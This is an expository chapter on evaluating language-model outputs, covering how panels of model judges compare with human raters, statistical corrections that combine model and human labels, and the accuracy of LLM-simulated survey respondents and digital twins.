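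If the quality of the items has a variance of 1 and each rater adds independent errors with a variance of 1, two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but one rater's scores have a correlation of 0.67 with the average of nine others. A model exactly as good as one more person would therefore appear much better than people if its correlation with the average were compared with the correlation between two people.

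He and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median of the other raters. When nine students rated the readability of code, Mistral Large seemed to do better than they did, with an agreement score of 0.28 against their 0.23 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On this fairer comparison, the students scored 0.40.

Looking only at disputed items also makes a model judge look better than it is compared with human raters. Researchers pick these items because the raters disagreed, partly through random errors that happened to differ, whereas the judge's errors have no influence on the selection. On code summaries on which three raters disagreed, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters scored about zero.

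To test whether this result was meaningful, He and colleagues used two human raters to pick the disputed summaries and treated the third as the model judge. The third rater "beat" the other two by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo beat them by only 0.26 and 0.30 in the same test, so its apparent advantage over human raters was smaller than that of an ordinary human rater.

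Pooling can also penalise a judge for agreeing with one of the raters. If three people give a summary 1, 3 and 5, the median is 3, and a judge that gives it a 5 is marked down. Even when the raters are unanimous, if they give nearly every item the same score, a few small deviations can reduce a judge's measured agreement to zero.

On the fairer comparison, the best judges from the original studies scored below people overall in all three collections, although the gap for readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. Two systems that combine several verdicts from one smaller model did about as well as people on readability, but one of them, SE-Jury, had an agreement of −0.19 on whether summaries of Java code were concise.

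He and colleagues propose ranking judges by a single score, on which 0 means random scoring and 1 means the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. The score compares the judge with individual raters and gives less weight to disputed items. In one collection, the most disputed half of the items got 17% of the weight. This weighting is sensible for measuring a judge's accuracy, but it gives the least weight to the items that matter most to a developer who cares about minority views.

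### Personas and discussion among judges

An easy way to make a panel look diverse is to give one model several personas, such as a strict teacher and a lenient one. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models label transcripts of tutoring sessions. In a preliminary test, agreement between labels depended more on the underlying model than on the expert persona it was given.

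Scarinci and colleagues similarly found that varying the model improved accuracy more than varying the prompt. Giving one model three prompts, one of which assigned it a role, raised accuracy from 88.0% to 89.9% on average, while using three different models with one prompt each gave 91.8%. A developer who can afford three verdicts per item should therefore get them from three companies' models.

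Judges can also discuss an item before giving a verdict. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted the Buenos Aires experiment for three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered alone, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, the answers they agreed on after discussion had 16% less error than the average of their first answers. Showing them one another's answers without discussion also helped, but less. Discussion also modestly improved how well they judged 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and predicted 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup, two tasks closer to ordinary rating and forecasting.

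Three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion, which suggests that the mixed group benefited from the differences between its models. But on three of the four tasks, a single model's own answers were more accurate than the mixed group's. Google's model was best at counting disks and predicting football, and Anthropic's was best at judging papers. Discussion is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which model is best for a task, but a set of human labels might identify the best model more cheaply.

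After a discussion, the models mostly repeated what the group had agreed. A developer should therefore save the verdicts each model gave before the discussion, since disagreement among them could show a person which judgements to check.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on comparing proposals for AI safety research, which is hard even for experts. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs and includes only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence.

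Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would often score five points above or below 50%, so 60% is weak evidence of skill. The gap between the model and the researchers is harder to attribute to chance.

A panel would help little here, because many independent votes are needed when each judge is barely better than guessing, and model panels have supplied two or three.

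Baig and colleagues built the test because some developers hope to automate safety research, which would require models to judge ideas whose value nobody can quickly check. The models' failure is specific to that kind of judgement, so it is weak evidence about whether they can check a product description.

### Dividing the work between models and people

Panels of language models are best suited to judgements where the standard is written down and the judge has the evidence. Checking whether a description supports a claim is a good example, and checking whether a reply breaks a clear rule is probably another. Panels are much less suited to deciding which of two decent replies people would prefer, or which research is worth doing. Even there, they may help by removing replies that almost everyone would reject, which leaves people more time for the close calls.

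Disagreement between the judges helps show which cases need human judgement. For 11% of the products in Amazon's data, fewer than 70% of the judges agreed, and these products accounted for about half of the panel's known errors. He, Zhou and colleagues used disagreement between six models to choose passages for experts to label and explain. A language model then used the explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. With the new instructions, models matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that experts had refined over six months.

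Reviewing only split verdicts can't find errors that all the judges share. On 319 of the 1,000 puzzles in Kohli's first collection, all nine judges gave the same answer, and 29 of those answers were wrong. People who reviewed every split verdict would look at 681 puzzles and still miss those 29 errors. They should also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts. Amazon audited 100 unanimous verdicts and found no errors, which is encouraging but compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

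A random sample of human judgements can also correct the panel's average:

$$\text{corrected average} = \text{panel's average on all items} + \big(\text{people's average} - \text{panel's average}\big)_{\text{sample}}.$$

Suppose a panel approves 80% of 10,000 replies, and people judge a random sample of 400. In the sample, the panel approves 82% and people approve 73%. The panel's rate is 9 points too high, so subtracting 9 points from 80% gives a corrected figure of 71%.

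If the panel and the people gave different verdicts on 15% of the sample, the standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 for the 400 human verdicts alone. The panel's 10,000 verdicts therefore add about as much information as 130 more human ones. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no way of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

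With more human ratings, a developer can learn how to combine the judges. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected five human ratings for each of 30,715 continuations of everyday conversations. Single judges were unreliable, but fitting a combination of them to the human ratings raised the correlation with people by about 30%. This required over 150,000 human labels, and a combination that suits chats about printers and recipes may not suit medical advice.

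The human-rated sample has to include replies from each model that the panel compares. If one judge favours replies from its own company's model, a correction based on other models' replies will not remove that advantage. The sample also goes out of date when a developer trains a model to score well with the panel, because the model may learn to write replies that the judges overrate, and the old sample will contain few such replies.

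## Language models as simulated members of the public

A developer can use a language model in two ways to learn whether retired people would find a chatbot's letter of apology tactful. The developer can ask the model whether the letter is tactful, which makes the model a judge, or ask how many retired people would call it tactful, which makes the model a simulated respondent. If the letter subtly blames its reader and most retired people would miss this, a good judge should still detect it, while a good simulated respondent should miss it as often as they do. Checking whether the simulation is right requires answers from retired people themselves.

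Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys, which have decades of human answers to compare with. This evidence applies only indirectly to ratings of chatbots, because a model's training data contains thousands of articles about presidential approval but probably very little about how people would rate a new reply.

### From demographic profiles to interviews

In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues proposed "silicon samples" in *Out of One, Many*. The researcher gives a model the demographic profile of a real survey respondent, asks it to answer as that person would, and repeats this for everyone in the survey. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues tried this with profiles from US election surveys and ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. The simulated averages were similar to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied less than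 the real ones.

Researchers have since given models far more information about each person, creating what they call digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes the best-known result, from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed over 1,000 Americans and gave a model the transcripts. The simulated people then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. They matched the real people's answers 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

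Dividing a simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers fairly allows for their inconsistency, but the resulting percentage makes the interviews look more informative than they are. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) cites a newer result in which survey and interview information raised accuracy on the same survey from 60.4% to 72.8%, while people repeated 79.5% of their own answers. By this measure, the simulation scored 92% with the extra information and 76% without it. Still, the information closed about two thirds of the gap between the simulation's accuracy and people's own consistency, which is impressive.

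*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also cites a favourable study, in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports that researchers led by the London School of Economics and New York University compared one commercial simulation with seven online sampling services, using 7,755 people in the UK, and that the results matched closely. At least two of the services were panels that people volunteer to join, so the match suggests that the simulation could replace a cheap panel, but not that either represents the UK.

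Long interviews are expensive, but a developer could spread the cost over thousands of items if the twins built from them could rate them all. The main doubt is whether the twins would be as accurate on new questions. *Probable but Not Valid* also cites a model that predicted people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that nobody had been asked, which is what a simulated rater faces with nearly every new reply.

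### Errors about the public and about groups

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published an experiment that compared digital twins with high-quality polls. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*, found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (see the chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*).

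Errors of this kind can cancel out in the overall result, as with the model that swaps two groups' answers. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of an equally large group approve of a reply. A simulation that gives 90% and 15% gets the overall approval rate of 52.5% exactly right, but it puts the gap between the groups at 75 percentage points instead of 15.

Another set of digital twins made the opposite error, understating the differences between groups. Verasight, which sells access to human survey panels and so has an interest in the outcome, tested THESEUS in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. The twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The error was 6.6 points for the whole public, 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the system's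 estimates for every group were too close to an even split. Shrinking the simulated gaps between groups would improve results like Pew's but make those from THESEUS worse, so a developer has to find out which error its own system makes.

Increasing the number of simulated twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because most of the error came from the model the twins shared. Making a random sample of real people ten times larger would have cut its random error by about two thirds.

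Some of the error in these comparisons may come from the human surveys. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Verasight reports that simulated and human answers differed by an average of 10 points for subgroups, and by up to 30 points for the smallest. But if a subgroup contains only ten people, chance alone gives their average a standard error of about 16 points on an evenly divided question.

Elections avoid this problem because everyone eventually learns the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 US Senate races in 2026, simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. With only 14 races, a difference that size is weak evidence that real polls are more accurate.

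### How many people a simulation is worth

An error of 7 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a developer could have bought instead. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, therefore measured simulations in people. A simulation is worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error is the same as that of $r$ people drawn at random:

$$r = \frac{V}{G},$$

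where $V$ is the average variance of one person's answer and $G$ is the simulation's average squared error. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, being worth 23 respondents means a typical error of about 10 points, and being worth 49 means about 7.

Bang and colleagues asked 16 models to estimate the percentage of a population that would choose each answer to 961 questions from older surveys. They compared the models' estimates with estimates that don't require a model.

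| Estimate | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 4 |
| Average result for other questions with the same answers | 8 |
| Another population's result for the same question | 10 |
| Five small open models | 6 to 8 |
| Best model, Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |

On 250 polls conducted after all the models had been trained, the models were as informative as 7 to 49 respondents. The newer polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. Combining all 16 models was barely better than using the best one alone on either set of questions.

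Accuracy varied widely between questions and populations. The tenth of questions that the best model predicted worst accounted for half of its squared error. The model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on surveys from Africa and Latin America and on one international collection. On the General Social Survey it was worth 345, probably because its training data included the published results, so tests that use this survey may overstate how accurate simulations are. Agreement between models doesn't protect against error, because when the best model was off by more than 5 points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time.

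A simulation of a group should at least be more accurate than assuming that the group thinks like the whole population. Bang and colleagues tested this on 20 groups in US polls, defined by traits such as age, party and ideology. Using the overall result for every group was as informative as polling 15 members of the group, while using GPT and Claude models was as informative as polling between 6 and 27. For men and women, whose answers are usually similar, the overall result was as informative as polling 179 members, and the best model as informative as polling 34. A developer who knows what the public thinks would therefore learn more about women's views by assuming that they match the public's than by asking a model about women separately.

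Models are similarly weak at predicting individuals' answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models with a simple lookup that predicts people's answers from their demographics. The lookup was right 58.9% of the time on the General Social Survey, and no model did better. Every model did much worse than the lookup on questions from the World Values Survey. But both the lookup and Bang and colleagues' overall result require real answers to the same question. The comparisons therefore show that simulation is a poor substitute for existing data, but they are weaker evidence against using it when no data exist.

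### Why simulations misrepresent people

One proposed explanation is that models learn about many groups from what other people write about them. Someone who writes about rural churchgoers, for example, may not be one, and is likely to describe what makes them unusual. A model asked to answer as a rural churchgoer may then reproduce that description. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers lean towards Western, English-speaking and urban populations, which fits the weak results for Africa and Latin America. A shortage of text can hardly explain the errors about Republicans, though, since they write a great deal online.

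Training may also narrow a model's answers, because a model trained on a single reward model's scores learns to give the favoured answer nearly every time, even when people are divided. This is useful in an assistant but harmful when the model is simulating the public. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), researchers recorded their predictions before surveying residents about subjects such as housing and walking. The simulated residents agreed with one another more than the real ones did. Their answers also overestimated how often people walk, putting it at a few times a week when the real average was closer to a few times a month. The simulation still correctly predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four ways the researchers grouped people.

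Prompts that contain only demographics make this narrowing worse. Suppose a prompt describes someone only as a White American man in his thirties who went to college and rarely follows politics, and 60% of such men would answer "yes" to a question. Predicting "yes" for all of them is right 60% of the time. Predicting "yes" for a random 60% of them and "no" for the rest reproduces the real split, but is right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. A developer who chooses the prompt with the best individual accuracy may therefore end up with simulated people who all give the same answer.

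This conflict also appears in practice. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that changing a prompt to better match individual people's answers can make the overall distribution of answers less accurate. On two survey questions, the variance of the models' predictions ranged from 0.24 to 1.64 times the variance of people's answers. On the one about vaccines, every model was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats.

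An obvious remedy is to include more about each person in the prompt. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) adds leanings on particular issues to the demographics, so that a simulated man might be more liberal than his political allies about regulating banks and more conservative about taxes. But when *Necessary for What?* (2026) gave models people's answers to other questions in two US surveys, the models still relied on demographic labels and understated the differences within groups. It may be simpler to ask for percentages directly, as Bang and colleagues did. Simulating 16 separate personas was not consistently better.

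A simulation can match the percentage of people who hold each opinion and still be wrong about which opinions go together. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions and found that simulated people's beliefs were connected differently from real people's. This matters for leaderboards that try to give each large group a model it likes. The polarised and mixed populations described earlier have identical win rates and differ only in which preferences belong to the same person. A simulation that gets those connections wrong could show a neglected group that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

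### Simulated discussion

Simulating a group discussion is harder still, because the model must reproduce how people influence one another. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested this by replaying 100 online discussions of a logic puzzle. In the puzzle's usual form, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other".

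Shao created one agent for each real participant and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion. The agents exchanged messages and then gave final answers, without seeing the correct answer or what the people had said. All the agents in the main experiment used one DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length first. The table shows how often everyone in a group ended with the same answer.

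| Groups compared | People | Chat agents | Reasoning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 24% | 86% | 96% |
| The 45 in which every person spoke | 51% | 85% | 96% |

The first row exaggerates the difference. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the scoring counted their last recorded answer, which made full agreement less likely. The second row is fairer and still gives gaps of 34.1 and 44.4 percentage points. Comparing only the answers that people submitted, in 98 groups, gave nearly the same gaps, 34.0 and 43.9. Shao adopted both comparisons after seeing the results, which would usually be a reason for suspicion, but here they made the finding smaller.

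The agents' agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "candle", 99% of the reasoning groups still reached agreement, but 74% of all reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Even when the reasoning agents could not see one another's messages, 91% of their groups agreed, so persuasion can't explain most of their agreement. Copies of one model tended to reach the same answer from different starting points. The chat agents did respond to each other's messages, which raised their rate of agreement from 31% to 87%.

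Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from another company, also agreed too often. But these results come from one puzzle with a correct answer, and Shao found too little agreement on a subjective task, so it would be a mistake to subtract 40 points from every simulated consensus. The results are still a good reason not to replace the human groups in a deliberation with simulated groups and treat the simulated groups' agreement as the public's.

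### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

A developer can often use simulated answers safely by combining them with real ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a way to do this for a single question:

1. Draw $n$ people at random from the target population and record their answers.
2. Have the model predict each of these people's answers from a profile, without seeing the real ones.
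3. Have it predict the answers of a much larger group from the same population, using the same kind of profile.
4. Adjust the people's average by the difference between the two simulated averages.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\bar Y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{large group}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}}\big),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of the real answers, each $\bar f$ is an average of predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how much to rely on the model. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the correction described earlier for a panel of model judges.

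Suppose 46% of 200 people approve of a reply, while the model predicts 58% for the same people and 61% for the population. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is $46 + 0.5 \times (61 - 58) = 47.5\%$. The model's 12-point overestimate cancels because it affects both simulated averages. The 3-point difference between those averages suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few people likely to approve.

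How much this helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between people's answers and the model's predictions for those same people. If the large group is large enough, the best choice of $\lambda$ makes the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of people's answers. The $n$ people are then worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$. The table gives the value of a sample of 200, assuming that the predictions vary as much as the answers do.

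| Correlation | Value with the best $\lambda$ | Value with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

Fully trusting a weak simulation is worse than ignoring it. Even with the best $\lambda$, a model that predicts the same answer for everybody doesn't improve the estimate, however close that answer is to the true average. If a model is given only each person's age and party, it can't improve the estimate more than a good statistical prediction from age and party would, and poststratification already uses that information. For a large improvement, a developer needs profiles that help predict how individuals differ, such as interviews or past ratings.

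Bang and colleagues instead combine people and simulations by treating a simulation worth $r$ respondents as $r$ extra people. If 60% of 50 people approve and a simulation worth 31 predicts 48%, the pooled estimate is $(50 \times 60 + 31 \times 48)/81 \approx 55\%$, and this estimate is worth 81 people on average. The gain is large for a sample of 50 but only about 3% for a sample of 1,000. At a correlation of 0.3, pooling with this simulation adds more than prediction-powered inference until the sample reaches about 310 people. Pooling is also riskier, because the 31 is an average over many questions and the model may be badly wrong about this one. Prediction-powered inference corrects the model with people's answers to the actual question.

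Real poll results helped most in predicting the answers of groups within the public. Suppose a poll finds that 55% of the public approve, while a model predicts 62% for the public and 70% for people over 60. Adding the predicted gap of 8 points to the real result gives 63% for the older group, and removes any error shared by both predictions. This adjustment raised the best model's accuracy from that of a poll of 27 group members to that of a poll of 116, and putting the overall result in the prompt raised it to that of a poll of 163. These results are the strongest evidence that simulation can be useful for small groups. But most of the polls concerned politics around a US election, where the differences between groups are well known, and the method won't correct a gap that the model exaggerates.

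Every such correction relies on the human sample consisting of real people from the right population. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone using five bot accounts to fill in surveys that pay $1 each could make $30,000 a month. If bots supply the supposedly human answers, a simulation may look accurate because it agrees with another model.

### Testing whether a simulation is good enough

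Suppose a developer wants to use simulated respondents from ten countries to choose the better reply in each of many pairs. It should test how often people in those countries would prefer the reply the simulation rejected. To do this, it should draw pairs at random from those it plans to evaluate, record the simulation's choices, and only then ask a sample of people from those countries. The replies should be newer than the model's training data. If the developer also cares about particular groups, it has to recruit enough members of each to test the simulation's choices for each group separately.

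The simulation should also have to outperform simply reusing earlier human answers. For questions that pollsters had asked again within five weeks, Bang and colleagues found that the earlier result was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents, while simulations that did not use it were as informative as 18 to 86. A developer with recent ratings of similar replies may have an equally good substitute for new ratings.

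A convincing test needs a fair number of pairs. If people clearly reverse the simulation's choice on 5% of pairs, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one reversal, so finding none is good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. With 200 people per pair, this takes 11,800 human judgements for one country. That is worth paying for if the simulation will judge 100,000 pairs, but not if it will judge only 100. The developer would also have to repeat the test after changing the model or moving to a very different kind of reply.

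Some uses of simulated respondents require much less evidence that their answers are accurate. If researchers use them only to find confusing questions before a survey begins, a wrong prediction wastes a few minutes, and the people who take the survey still give their own answers.
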